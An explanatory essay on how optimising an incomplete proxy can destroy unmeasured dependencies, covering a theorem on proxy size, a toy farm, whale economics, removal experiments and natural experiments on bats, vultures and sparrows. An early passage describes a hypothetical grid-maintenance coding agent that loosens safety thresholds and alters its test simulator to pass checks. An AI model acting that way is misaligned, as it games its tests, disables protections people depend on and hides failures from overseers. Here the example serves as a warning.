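Here p is the average chance, over the environments a capable agent might face, that it could bring about a particular outcome, using the outcome for which that average is highest. D measures the gap between acceptable performance and that of an agent pursuing an arbitrary goal. When p is small, the best outcome will probably be out of reach, and so will the second best, so the proxy has to rank a long list of alternatives correctly.

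Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. The agent is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The reward counts these shutdowns as failures, although the grid depends on them. Designers could correct this mistake once they had seen it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible mistakes to exclude in advance.

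The bound can be low enough to be practical. Suppose acceptable performance is 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields 0.01 (with the allowance for variation that the theorem requires), and p is one in a million. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, less than a typical phone photo. It becomes impractical only if outcomes are far less attainable than in this example, or if acceptable ones are so rare that finding even one takes an enormous amount of information. The researchers think both are true of complex environments, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes.

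The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People's preferences are not like that, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. A second version groups similar outcomes and gives a similar bound, but still treats the groups as unrelated. We should therefore take the result as a warning about very capable agents in unfamiliar conditions, not as proof that no proxy of reasonable size could be safe.

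Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, pursuing even a proxy with very little information can improve on the starting point if the agent's ability to pursue it is limited by the right amount. Stopping at (4,2) in Neth's example follows the same logic. The theorem shows only that a right amount exists, and finding it requires some way to notice that things are getting worse.

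An agent that breaks a vase leaves people worse off than if they had never used it, but nobody would call that catastrophic. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, therefore uses two reference points to judge how bad an outcome has to be to count as a catastrophe. Baseline value is what people would have without the agent. Orthogonal value is what they would get from a very simple course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as a world whose contents were shuffled at random. The degree of catastrophe is how far the agent moves people from baseline value towards orthogonal value. If we set orthogonal value at zero in Neth's example, the drop from 6 to 4.25 is about 29 per cent of that distance.

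They explain the gap between the two values partly by human effort and partly by evolution. People evolved to need what was already there, such as oxygen in the air, so the present state of the world meets needs that nobody has had to write down. An agent that rearranges the world can therefore destroy things that even a careful list of human achievements would leave out.

### When the omitted thing feeds the measure

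In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, diversity of content and advertising revenue compete for the same attention, so the agent can sacrifice one for the other indefinitely. Step 2 of the proof assumes that reducing an omitted attribute frees resources for the proxy. Spiders and rice are different because the rice depends on the spiders. Killing spiders frees nothing in the long run and reduces the amount of rice the field can grow, but this loss comes after the immediate benefit of spraying.

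A toy farm with invented numbers illustrates this, and is small enough to compute an impact measure's penalties by hand. The level of predators, E, starts at 1 and can fall to 0.5, 0.25 or 0. The field yields 4 + 4E tonnes in a season without spraying and 5 + 4E with it. Spraying lowers E by one level for the next season, and not spraying raises it by one level, up to 1. Once E reaches 0, the predators never return.

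| Season | Predators if always sprayed | Yield if always sprayed | Yield if never sprayed | Total gain or loss from spraying so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 8 | −5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 8 | −8 |

At any given level of predators, spraying adds one tonne to that season's yield. An agronomist who sprayed half the field for one season, assuming both halves had the same level of predators, would measure a one-tonne gain in season 1 and again in season 5. By then the farm does need insecticide, because without it the yield would be only 4 tonnes. The trial correctly shows whether to spray in a given season, but a farmer who follows it every season loses three tonnes a year.

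Better seed can hide such a loss, as it did in the Corn Belt. Suppose it adds a further tonne to the yield each season from the second onwards. The sprayed field yields 9, 8, 8, 8 and 9 tonnes, which looks steady. With the same seed, the unsprayed field would have risen from 8 tonnes to 12.

Neth considers a cautious rule of maximising the proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. This might help, but he warns that the harm may come late or have other causes. On the toy farm, a farmer who stops spraying after the disappointing second harvest gets 5 tonnes in season 3, one less than by spraying again. Someone who judged the decision by that result would conclude that stopping was a mistake, but the yield then recovers to 6 tonnes in season 4 and 8 in season 5. A farmer who waits for one more bad harvest before stopping is too late, because the third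 spraying eliminates the predators.

The toy farm is less worrying than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in one respect. An agent that understood the farm perfectly would spare the predators if it gave enough weight to future harvests. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, even an agent that understands the world perfectly drives the omitted attributes to their minimum values, because lowering them raises the value of its proxy.

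How much weight is enough depends on the discount factor, γ, the value today of a tonne that arrives next season. With a discount factor of 0.9, next season's tonne counts as 0.9 of a tonne, and one from the season after as 0.81. Over an endless run of seasons, constant spraying is worth

9 + 7γ + 6γ² + 5γ³/(1 − γ)

and never spraying is worth 8/(1 − γ). Subtracting one from the other and simplifying, constant spraying wins when

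1 − 2γ − γ² − γ³ > 0

which is true only if γ is below about 0.39. A farmer would have to treat next season's tonne as worth less than two fifths of this season's, which corresponds to an interest rate of over 150 per cent.

Those are only two of the possible policies. Spraying once and then resting the field gains one tonne now and loses two next season, so it is worthwhile when γ is below 0.5. Between about 0.28 and 0.5, the best plan is to spray every other season, which keeps the predators alive but reduces the average harvest from 8 tonnes to 7.5. For a farmer who starts with all the predators, spraying until they are gone is the best plan only if γ is below about 0.28.

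Few landowners are that impatient, but a tenant with a 60 per cent chance of losing the land each year has good reason to act as though they were. Even at an ordinary interest rate of 5 per cent, the tenant's effective discount factor is about 0.38. Designers can create the same incentive in an AI agent through their choice of discount factor or scoring period. An agent that maximises a single season's harvest will always spray. One that maximises the total harvest over five seasons will leave the predators alone for four and spray in the fifth, because whoever farms the field next will bear the loss.

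### A fully informed owner can still exhaust a stock

The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that an owner may choose to destroy a living resource even when it has no competitors, understands the consequences and faces no deadline. His best-known example was the blue whale, which reproduces slowly. Suppose, with invented figures, that one company owns a whale population worth 100 million dollars if caught now. If the population grows by at most 5 per cent a year, the company can catch at most 5 million dollars' worth a year without reducing it. If it catches all the whales now and invests the money at 8 per cent, it will receive 8 million a year indefinitely. Catching them all therefore earns more, and a more accurate count of the whales would only make the company more certain of that.

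The calculation ignores the cost of finding the last whales and assumes that the price does not fall when the company sells them all at once. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, explains that Clark's result applies when profit rises in proportion to the catch. If each additional animal is worth less than the one before, the size of the population matters as well as the interest rate. Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found that when the interest rate exceeds the rate at which a species can grow, extinction is the most profitable choice only if the population starts small.

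An owner can also find extinction profitable when the interest rate is low. Many species have a minimum viable population, below which deaths exceed births. Cropper proves that if the stock is only slightly above that level, and harvesting is still profitable below it, the owner earns more by taking what is left. The population would recover so slowly that the later profits are not worth waiting for. Earlier users, who had no property rights and no reason to hold back, may have depleted the stock to that point.

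The toy farm behaves in a similar way, although predators in a rice field only support the product, while whales are the product. An owner who has a discount factor of 0.3 and knows every number in the model does best to spray every other season if the predators start at their full level, and the predators survive. If a previous farmer has already reduced the predators to 0.25, the same owner does best to spray again, which wipes them out.

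## Finding a dependency by taking something away

The owner of the toy farm knows exactly how much the predators add to the harvest. On a real farm somebody has to find out, and the most direct way is to remove the predators and see how the crop does without them. Ecologists call this a removal experiment. It has five steps:

1. Choose a component of the system, such as a predator or a pollinator.
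2. Keep it out of some plots by hand, with a net, or with a poison that kills little else.
3. Leave similar plots untouched as controls.
4. Measure the same outcome in both.
5. Repeat the comparison in enough places and years to separate the effect from chance.

The controls are needed because plots also change for reasons other than the removal. If a field yields 8 tonnes one year and 6 the next, after someone removes its spiders, drought could explain the drop. But drought is a poor explanation if the field next door kept its spiders and still yielded 8 tonnes.

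### Paine's starfish

The best-known removal experiment began in June 1963 at Mukkaw Bay, on the Pacific coast of Washington State. Mussels, barnacles and seaweeds compete for space on the rock there, and the starfish *Pisaster ochraceus* eats the mussels and barnacles. The zoologist Robert Paine suspected that the starfish stopped any one species from taking over. He cleared the starfish from a stretch of shore 8 metres long and 2 metres high, kept them out, and left the stretch beside it alone (Paine, 1966, *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity*).

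By September barnacles had covered 60 to 80 per cent of the free space. By the following June mussels and goose-necked barnacles were crowding them out. Most of the seaweeds were disappearing for lack of room, and the chitons and larger limpets that grazed there had left. The cleared stretch went from 15 species to 8, while the control looked the same.

Removing the starfish also affected species that it does not eat. It displaced a sponge and the sea slug that feeds on it, and thinned out the anemones. Paine had recorded starfish eating 1,049 food items, but no number of such records could have shown that a sponge depended on the starfish. The experiment also tested whether another predator could replace the starfish. A predatory snail that eats the same barnacles became 10 to 20 times as common in the cleared stretch, with no apparent effect on the number of species. A snail drills into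 one barnacle at a time and leaves the shell in place, whereas a starfish can pull off 20 to 60 at once and expose bare rock.

The total mass of living things went up on the stretch cleared of starfish. Anyone managing that shore to maximize the weight of shellfish would have recorded the removal as an improvement.

One cleared stretch and one control are weak evidence, and Paine later called the paper "a rush job characteristic of an eager assistant professor". But the result has held up. In *A Short-Term Experimental Investigation of Resource Partitioning* (1971), removing a different starfish species from a New Zealand shore for nine months let mussels spread and cut the number of species in the invaded area from 20 to 14. Robles, Desharnais and colleagues, in *Complex equilibria in the maintenance of boundaries*, reduced starfish numbers on a larger scale in British Columbia. Mussel beds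 again extended down the shore, while the control beds stayed in place.

The usual summary, that predators increase diversity, has not held up. Lafferty and Suchanek (2016), in *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment*, point out that Paine counted only species living on the rock. A thick mussel bed also shelters worms, snails and other small animals among its shells and in the mud beneath. On Tatoosh Island, also in Washington State, a full count gives about 45 species where starfish keep the mussels down and more than 300 where they don't. The same removal therefore halves diversity or multiplies it more than sixfold, depending on what the ecologist counts. Paine had warned that he had no data on the smaller animals, but Lafferty and Suchanek estimate that only about one in a hundred of the papers that cite him specify which species he counted. The outcome measure an experimenter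 chooses can leave things out, just as a yield figure does.

### Bagged, open and hand-pollinated flowers

On farms, the most common removal experiment needs only a mesh bag. Researchers tie it over some flower buds before they open, so that wind can reach the flowers but insects can't. They leave other flowers open. They pollinate a third group by hand, as well as leaving it open to insects, to find out what the plant can produce when pollen is plentiful. Comparing the three groups gives two numbers:

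dependence = 1 − (yield without pollinators ÷ yield with pollinators)

deficit = 1 − (yield of open flowers ÷ yield of hand-pollinated flowers)

The dependence ratio is the share of the crop that would be lost if every pollinator disappeared. The deficit is the share already missing because too little pollen arrives. "Yield with pollinators" can mean the yield from either open or hand-pollinated flowers, and the choice makes a large difference where bees are scarce. The table shows this with invented numbers of fruit per 100 flowers.

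| | Plenty of bees | Few bees left |
|---|---|---|
| Bagged flowers | 20 | 20 |
| Open flowers | 60 | 25 |
| Hand-pollinated flowers | 80 | 80 |
| Dependence, using open flowers | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Dependence, using hand-pollinated flowers | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Deficit | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The plant is the same in both columns, but when most of the bees have gone, a researcher who compares only bagged and open flowers will conclude that the crop hardly needs them. The same problem arises with predators on the toy farm. Removing all the predators from an unsprayed field cuts the yield from 8 tonnes to 4, a dependence of 0.5. After two sprayings, removing those that are left cuts it from 5 tonnes to 4, a dependence of 0.2. After three, there are none left to remove, so the measured dependence is zero.

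Siopa, Carvalheiro and colleagues (2024), in *Animal-pollinated crops and cultivars*, therefore recommend using all three treatments. They compared the two ways of calculating dependence across 170 studies of 91 crops. Using hand-pollinated flowers gave a higher figure in 51 per cent of cases and a lower one in 26 per cent. On average, the figure was about 4.7 per cent higher. Some lower figures are to be expected because handling can damage a flower and yields vary by chance.

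Testing single flowers can also exaggerate dependence. A plant has limited sugar and may divert more of it to a well-pollinated flower at the expense of the others. Pollinating every flower on the plant would then add less than the test suggests. For this reason, Siopa and colleagues prefer to treat whole branches or plants. Their data support this only weakly. Dependence differed somewhat across experimental scales overall, but no two scales differed clearly from each other.

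Three years of such tests in Indiana revealed a dependency that growers had not noticed. In *Evidence of widespread pollen limitation in diverse specialty crops on commercial farms*, Stroh, Leach and colleagues (2025) bagged some flowers, left others open and hand-pollinated a third group on 30 farms, usually with 20 samples of each treatment in a field. They brushed pollen onto apple and blueberry flowers and held a vibrating wand to each tomato flower for about four seconds to imitate a bumblebee. The need for insects was most obvious in watermelons, where only one bagged flower produced a melon in three years.

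Tomatoes can fertilise themselves, and earlier American studies had found no shortage of pollen in open fields. Growers in Indiana put no hives in their tomato fields and told the researchers they doubted any bees were there. Yet the open flowers set more fruit than the bagged ones, and the hand-pollinated flowers set more still. Open flowers yielded 35 per cent less than hand-pollinated ones, counting both the number of tomatoes and their weight. Insect pests, which growers do manage, rarely reduce the yield by more than 10 per cent. The 35 per cent is probably too high for a whole field, because the team treated one cluster of flowers per plant and the plant may have put more of its resources into that cluster. Even half that loss would exceed the usual loss to pests.

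In apples, the measured benefit of hand pollination depended on the date. Soon after bloom, hand pollination had raised the share of flowers bearing fruit by 7 or 8 percentage points. By harvest the advantage had gone, because growers thin the young fruit so that the rest grow larger. A hard frost during bloom in 2023 also made the shortage of pollen look smaller that year, because it cut the number of Honeycrisp apples on both open-pollinated and hand-pollinated branches.

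### How many crops depend on pollinators

Reviews of these experiments usually begin with *Importance of pollinators in changing landscapes for world crops* (Klein, Vaissière and colleagues, 2006). The team found that 87 of 115 leading food crops produce more fruit, vegetables or seed when animals pollinate them, and 28 do not. But crops that gain from pollinators supply only 35 per cent of the world's food production by weight, while crops that don't, mostly cereals and sugar cane, supply 60 per cent. The team could not classify the other 5 per cent.

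Crops that depend on pollinators to some degree supply 35 per cent of the world's food by weight, but losing pollinators would reduce the supply by less than that, because most of these crops would still yield something. More than a third of that weight comes from crops such as potatoes and manioc, which farmers grow from tubers or cuttings and which need pollinators only when breeders want seed for new varieties. Removing pollinators from a potato field would have no effect on the harvest, however many seasons the experiment ran, even though later varieties depend on pollination.

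Klein and colleagues also graded 107 crops by how much production falls without pollinators. Thirteen crops, including cocoa, vanilla and watermelon, lost at least 90 per cent. Another 30 lost 40 to 90 per cent, 27 lost 10 to 40 per cent, and 21 lost less than 10 per cent. Seven lost nothing, and the remaining nine had not been adequately studied. For most of the crops that benefit from pollinators, the evidence came from experiments that compared plants with and without access to them. For ten, the evidence was indirect, such as proof that the plant cannot fertilise itself and that wind cannot pollinate it.

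The newer list by Siopa and colleagues covers 141 crops and puts 74 per cent of them above the 40 per cent line, compared with 43 of 91, or 47 per cent, in the older review. It draws on *PolLimCrop, a global dataset of pollen limitation in crops* (Siopa, Castro and colleagues, 2023), which holds 1,169 hand-pollination experiments from 62 countries. Using hand-pollinated flowers raised the estimates, but not enough to explain most of the difference. The newer list contains different crops, and where both calculations were available the team kept the larger result, which raises the figures whenever the two differ by chance. Some values also rest on very little data, as 27 of the 91 crops in the comparison have only one entry.

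None of these figures tells us whether farms are short of bees now. For that, Reilly, Artz and colleagues (2020), in *Crop production in the USA is frequently limited by a lack of pollinators*, counted bees and measured production of seven crops at 131 sites in the United States and part of Canada. They did not remove anything. They asked which of three lines best fitted the relation between bee visits and production:

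- a line that rises throughout, which means that every site needs more visits;
- a flat line, which means that no site does;
- a line that rises and then levels off, which means that only the sites on the slope do.

Five of the seven crops showed some shortage of pollinators. Apple production rose with pollinator visits across the whole range. In cherries, and in blueberries outside Florida, 64 to 94 per cent of the sampled strips were in the range where production still rose with visits. Almonds, pumpkins and watermelons showed little or no shortage.

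A crop can depend on bees and still show a flat line. Almonds and watermelons depend heavily on bees, but the fields in the study already had enough of them, as in Simpson's blueberry example, or lacked something else, such as water, that limited production first. Even when the line rises, bees may not have caused the extra fruit, because a well-kept orchard may both attract more bees and bear more. Reilly and colleagues checked their blueberry results against hand-pollination data, and the two methods broadly agreed.

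Growers rent honeybees but get wild bees free, and counting their visits gives some idea of how much the wild bees matter. Wild bees made 26 per cent of visits on average, but three quarters in Pennsylvania's pumpkin fields. In apples and tart cherries, they made fewer visits than honeybees but left an estimated one and a half to two times as much pollen per visit, so they delivered about as much pollen in total, or slightly more.

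*Insufficient pollinator visitation often limits yield in crop systems worldwide* (Turo, Reilly and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to 32 crops in 120 study systems. It found too few visits in 28 to 61 per cent of the systems, most often in blueberry, coffee and apple. In the affected crops, raising visits in every field to the level of the busiest tenth would close 63 per cent of the gap between low-yielding and high-yielding fields. The team's blog post of the same title describes the increase in insects as realistic and sometimes quite small, but in its example from eight systems, hourly visits per 100 flowers would have to rise about ninefold, from 4 to 37. The data are also uneven, with 701 fields in Europe and 33 in Africa.

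Neither the type of crop nor its expected reliance on pollinators predicted where visits would fall short. Indiana's field tomatoes had the clearest deficit of any crop in the study, although the standard tables list their dependence on pollinators as low. A farmer who used those tables to decide where to look for trouble would have checked the tomatoes last.

### Cages for predators

Predators are harder to exclude than bees because they are already in the crop. Ecologists use exclosures, which are cages or nets that keep predators out while leaving the plants and their pests inside. Wide mesh stops birds and bats but lets insects through, while fine mesh also stops flying parasitoids. Closing a net at dusk and opening it at dawn excludes bats but not birds. To exclude spiders and ground beetles, researchers also have to sink the sides of the cage into the soil and trap or pick out any already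 inside.

They then compare the number of pests, the damage to the plants and, ideally, the harvest. Counting pests is quicker than measuring the harvest, but plants can often tolerate some damage, so more pests do not necessarily reduce the harvest.

A cage that keeps predators out also shades the plants, slows the wind and holds in moisture, any of which may help or harm the pest. It can trap pests that would have flown away, or shut out pests that would have flown in. Keeping out birds may spare the spiders that birds eat, and the extra spiders may then eat enough pests to hide the birds' contribution to pest control. To separate the effect of the predators from that of the cage, researchers build a second cage with the same frame and netting but gaps that let predators through. If pests multiply in the closed cage but not in the one with gaps, shade is an unlikely cause. The size of the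 gaps is a compromise, since larger ones admit predators more freely but also let in more light and wind.

Chinese researchers avoided these problems by using a selective insecticide against midge larvae in rice, which let them leave the field uncovered, but few components can be targeted with a poison that specific.

### Small plots and short seasons

Animals move between plots, which can bias the result in either direction. The experiment understates the predators' effect if they return to a cleared plot from surrounding fields, and overstates it if those driven out gather in the neighboring control plot. A small plot also sits in a landscape that still has its pollinators and predators, so the result may not hold if a whole district loses them.

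Most experiments are short. A pollination bag stays on for one bloom and a cage for a season. Paine kept his shore clear for longer, but even he wrote that it had not settled into its final state. A dependency that works through the soil could easily go unnoticed in that time. During a three-year trial, a temperate field would lose only about 1.5 per cent of its soil carbon, and the effect on the crop would presumably be even smaller.

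The answer may also depend on what else the farmer applies. Ramos, Bustamante and colleagues (2018), in *Crop fertilization affects pollination service provision*, counted insects on common beans at 35 sites in the Brazilian savannah, where farmers used between 36 and 130 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. Averaging their best statistical models gives a benefit from native pollinators proportional to

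638.5 − 6.8N

where N is kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. The benefit shrinks as nitrogen rises and reaches zero at about 94 kilograms. An exclusion experiment on a heavily fertilised farm might then find that native bees contribute nothing, and the same experiment on a poorer neighbour's land might find the opposite. The evidence is tentative. A model with nitrogen alone fitted slightly better than the one in which nitrogen changed the effect of bees, and for total yield per hectare the best model included neither.

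### Choosing what to remove

All these faults have partial remedies, such as larger plots, longer trials and better cages. The more basic difficulty is that someone must suspect a component matters before removing it. Paine chose starfish because he had seen them massed just below the mussels. Researchers who thought midges were root pests had no reason to ask whether rice depended on them.

Testing everything is impractical. Removing each of the 765 species that Settle's team found in Javanese rice fields would take 765 experiments, before any replication, and many would show no effect because of redundancy. Detecting redundancy requires removing species together, and 765 species make 292,230 pairs. Ecologists can shorten the work by removing whole groups, such as all flying insects, and then dividing any group that proves important. But they still have to draw up the groups, and any component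 they leave out goes untested.

### Biosphere 2

Researchers can also run the test in reverse, by sealing off a system with everything its designers think it needs and waiting to see what fails. Biosphere 2, a glass-and-steel enclosure of about 1.3 hectares in the Arizona desert, came close to this. It cost roughly 200 million dollars to design and build. Its builders gave it farmland, a small rainforest, a savannah, a marsh and an ocean with a coral reef, and in 1991 eight people moved in for two years.

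*Biosphere 2 and Biodiversity*, by Joel Cohen and David Tilman, reviewed the results in *Science* in 1996. Over 16 months, oxygen fell from 21 per cent of the air to about 14 per cent, a level normally found at altitudes above 5,000 metres, and managers had to pump more in. Of 25 vertebrate species, 19 died out. So did every pollinator, which doomed most of the plants to disappear eventually. Vines overran other plants, and ants swarmed through the building. The designers had supplied pollinators because they knew the plants needed them, but they evidently did not know everything the pollinators needed.

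The missing oxygen was hard to trace. Microbes in the rich soil were using it up and giving off carbon dioxide, so carbon dioxide should have risen by about as much as oxygen fell. It rose much less because the building's bare concrete was absorbing it. Anyone relying on the carbon dioxide reading alone would have badly underestimated the soil's effect on oxygen.

Biosphere 2 revealed needs missing from its designers' list without anyone having to guess them beforehand, which no removal experiment can do. It is much worse at identifying causes, because there was one building and no control, and so many things went wrong together that it is hard to tell which loss led to which. We may also learn little about ordinary farmland from some of the failures, since a small sealed volume of air changes far faster than the atmosphere. A test of this kind exposes a missing need only by letting something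 fail, and the crew could survive that because oxygen could be pumped in from outside.

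## Finding a dependency when disease or policy removes a species

When an outside event removes a component of a system in some places and not others, researchers can compare the two in what they call a natural experiment. No authority would let an ecologist kill most of the bats in 245 American counties to see how farms managed without them, but a fungus did roughly that between 2006 and 2017, while hundreds of other counties kept their bats. A natural experiment covers far more ground than one that uses a cage or net to exclude a species. But the researcher doesn't choose which places lose the species, so the affected places may already differ from the rest.

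### Difference-in-differences

The usual way to deal with this is a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in places that lost the species with the change elsewhere over the same period. Suppose a bat disease reaches some counties, and farmers use these invented amounts of insecticide, in kilograms per square kilometre:

| | Before the disease | After the disease | Change |
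|---|---|---|---|
| Counties with the disease | 7 | 10 | +3 |
| Counties without it | 5 | 6 | +1 |

The affected counties used 3 kilograms more than before, but use also rose where the bats were healthy, so the disease probably doesn't explain all of the increase. After the disease they used 4 kilograms more than the other counties, but they already used 2 more to begin with. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

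(10 − 7) − (6 − 5) = 2

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that stays fixed in a county, such as its soil, and of anything that changes equally everywhere, such as the price of insecticide.

The answer is correct only if use in the affected counties would have risen by 1 without the disease, from 7 to 8. This is the parallel trends assumption, which says that without the event both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. If a new crop pest was spreading through the same region and would have raised use to 9 anyway, losing the bats added only 1. Nobody can observe what use would have been in the affected counties with healthy bats, so researchers check whether use changed by similar amounts in the two groups in the years before the event. If it did, the assumption is more believable, although something else could still have started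 at the same time as the disease.

The comparison counties must also be unaffected by the event. Moths that bats no longer eat can fly into a comparison county, and if farmers there spray more as a result, the estimate will be too low.

### Bats, insecticide and infant deaths

White-nose syndrome, a fungal disease, wakes bats during hibernation, so they use up their energy and starve. It was first seen in New York State in 2006 and has spread to 40 states. To estimate what farmers and their neighbours had gained from bats, the economist Eyal Frank compared 245 counties that the disease had reached by 2017 with 940 that it had not (*The economic impacts of ecosystem disruptions*, 2024).

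The comparison is stronger because the disease reached different counties in different years, whereas a recession or a new farm law would usually affect many counties in the same year. Frank told New Scientist, in an article republished by EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, that counties changed in the same way once the disease reached them, whatever the year.

Farmers in affected counties responded by spraying more insecticide. One year after the disease arrived, they used about 1 kilogram more per square kilometre than farmers elsewhere, and after five years about 2 kilograms more. The increase averaged 31.1 per cent. Cropland area did not change, but crop revenue fell by nearly 29 per cent. Frank concludes that insecticide controlled pests less well than bats had, which probably lowered crop quality.

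Infant mortality from causes other than accidents and homicides rose by 7.9 per cent in the affected counties, an estimated 1,334 extra deaths by 2017. Frank attributes these deaths to the extra insecticide and values them at 12.4 billion dollars, using the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure for the value of preventing a death. He puts farmers' losses at 26.9 billion dollars. Newsweek gives the total as 39.6 billion, although the two parts add up to 39.3 billion. On these figures, insecticide was a poor substitute for the bats, and some of the harm fell on families who may have had nothing to do with farming.

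Frank also ran placebo checks, which apply the same method to an outcome that the event should not affect. Extra insecticide should not cause more infants to die in accidents or homicides, and those deaths did not change. If they had risen too, a general decline in living conditions would have been a more likely explanation. According to the environmental news site Mongabay, he looked at weather, crop mix, unemployment and opioid-related deaths as well, and none explained the increase.

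Other results are harder to interpret. The Davidson Institute, an Israeli science education organisation, reports that Frank found no link between bat losses and birth weight, though we might expect lower birth weights if insecticide harmed babies before birth. He also could not identify how infants were exposed. His results do not fit exposure through food, so air and water are the most likely routes.

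### The dispute over the bat study

*The long shadow of biodiversity loss* (Larsen, Engist and Noack, 2024), a commentary published with the study in *Science*, called the work important for deciding how to spend scarce conservation money. But it noted that experiments in which researchers change the number of species themselves are the "gold standard". Paul Ferraro, a sustainability researcher at Johns Hopkins University, called the study the most convincing evidence so far of such harm from a wildlife collapse, but said he would not change public policy because of one study.

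*Bats, bugs, and babies* (Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues, 2025) is a much harsher response from German toxicologists and statisticians, several of whom work on pesticide safety at the country's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. They argue that Frank had no basis for saying that insecticide caused the deaths. He showed that insecticide use and infant deaths both rose after the disease arrived, but did not test whether deaths rose most where insecticide use rose most. The estimated effect on infant deaths also fell between the fourth and fifth years, while the effect on insecticide use kept growing.

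This objection is sound. Even if losing the bats caused the deaths, it could have done so by some means other than insecticides. The Davidson Institute suggests, for example, that insects the bats would have eaten may have spread disease. Frank replies that farmers use many insecticides, whose effects on health are probably not proportional to the dose, so his design could not measure how deaths vary with the amount used. That explains why he did not run the test, but he still has not shown that insecticides caused the deaths.

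The estimate of infant deaths is also imprecise. Of the yearly estimates after the disease arrived, only the fourth year's is clearly different from zero. The overall effect becomes statistically significant when Frank combines the years in pairs. Combining years is a common way to reduce noise, but a result that depends on it is less secure than one that shows up every year.

Marx-Stoelting and colleagues also point to an analysis in Frank's supplement that used surveys of actual bat losses. Losing 100,000 bats, the median loss for a county, was associated with 0.007 extra infant deaths per 1,000 births. The arrival of the disease was associated with 0.54, nearly 80 times as many. Frank cautioned that the surveys covered individual sites and were not designed to represent whole counties. Errors from applying them to whole counties could make the effect of bat losses look too small, but it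 is hard to know whether they could explain such a large gap.

Some of their other objections are weaker. The group objects that Frank moved every county's starting date back by two years, the median time officials took to confirm the disease after first suspecting it. This is bound to be wrong for some counties, but random errors of this kind should more often blur a real effect than create a false one. The group also argues that county averages can mislead about individual mothers. That is true in general, but the disease struck whole counties, so comparing counties is a reasonable way to measure its effect.

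Frank's best reply is that any other cause would have had to follow the disease from county to county in the same years. Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues (2025), in *Critical discussion of recently published claims of a causal relationship*, answer that mothers' ages and marriage rates did change slightly after the disease arrived, and that Frank's main estimate does not adjust for this. They also could not rerun the analysis, because his agreement with the data provider prevents him from sharing the infant mortality records. The increase in spraying is better supported, because it grew steadily and farmers who had lost their bats had an obvious reason to spray. The link from spraying to infant deaths is plausible but much less certain.

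### India's vultures

Indian farmers poisoned most of the country's vultures without knowing it. Diclofenac, a common human painkiller, became much cheaper after its patent expired in the early 1990s, and from 1994 farmers gave it to their cattle. Vultures that ate a carcass with even a small residue of the drug developed kidney failure and died within weeks. India may once have had more than 50 million vultures, and over 95 per cent of them disappeared within a few years. Scientists did not identify the cause until 2004.

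Farmers had relied on vultures to dispose of dead livestock. Hindus do not eat cows, Muslims do not eat animals that die without halal slaughter, and few places had incinerators. Vultures can strip a cow to the bone in 40 minutes, and their stomach acid kills most of the bacteria in the meat. After the vultures died out, carcasses rotted on the edges of towns or ended up in rivers. Dogs and rats ate only some of the meat, and they can spread rabies and other diseases.

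Frank and Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, estimated how many people died as a result of the vulture collapse. Nobody had counted vultures district by district beforehand, so they used range maps to separate districts that had probably had many vultures from those that had probably had few. They compared registered deaths from all causes in 153 districts between 1988 and 2005.

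Death rates in the two groups moved together until 1993. They then rose in the vulture districts, and the gap between the groups levelled off around 2000, when few vultures remained. For 2000 to 2005, Frank and Sudarshan's preferred estimate is 0.48 extra deaths a year per 1,000 people, an increase of 4.7 per cent. They calculate that this amounts to 104,386 extra deaths a year, at a cost of 69.4 billion dollars.

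If rotting carcasses caused the deaths, the increase should be larger where there was more livestock, and it was larger by 0.6 deaths per 1,000 people in districts with above-average herds. It was also larger in towns, which often have carcass dumps on their outskirts. These patterns make a general rise in mortality a less likely explanation, although the livestock result becomes much smaller and uncertain when districts are compared only with others in the same state.

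The main doubt is whether something else raised death rates in the vulture districts after 1993. The estimate for 2000 to 2005 is 1.26 extra deaths per 1,000 people if the analysis controls only for changes across India's large administrative zones. It falls to 0.48 with a separate trend for each state, and to 0.40 when districts are compared only within their own state. In a larger sample of 324 districts, the estimate with state trends is 0.26 and is not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the estimate for towns stays at about 0.65. Stricter controls may also remove some of the real effect, because vultures disappeared across whole states at once.

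Another weakness is that the death register misses about half of all deaths. If officials in the vulture districts had started recording a larger share of deaths after 1993, recorded deaths would have risen even if no more people were dying. Controlling for state trends reduces this problem because states run the registers, but it would not correct for differences in recording between districts in the same state.

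### China's campaign against sparrows

In 1958 China's government launched a campaign against four pests. It included sparrows because they ate grain. People destroyed nests, broke eggs and banged pots to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

Adult sparrows eat grain, but they feed their chicks insects, which can make up 70 to 80 per cent of a fledgling's diet. The biologist Zhu Xi had warned Mao Zedong of this, citing a Prussian campaign against sparrows in 1744 that ended in pest outbreaks. Biologists therefore knew about the dependency, but the government left it out of its plan. By late 1959 insects were stripping trees in major cities, and in 1960 Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests.

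The harvest failed in the same years, and between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, estimated how much the loss of sparrows contributed. They had no sparrow counts from the 1950s, so they used modern sightings, climate and soil to work out which counties suited the birds best. They took harvest figures from local histories of 610 rural counties. Committees compiled these histories decades later, when officials had less reason to exaggerate.

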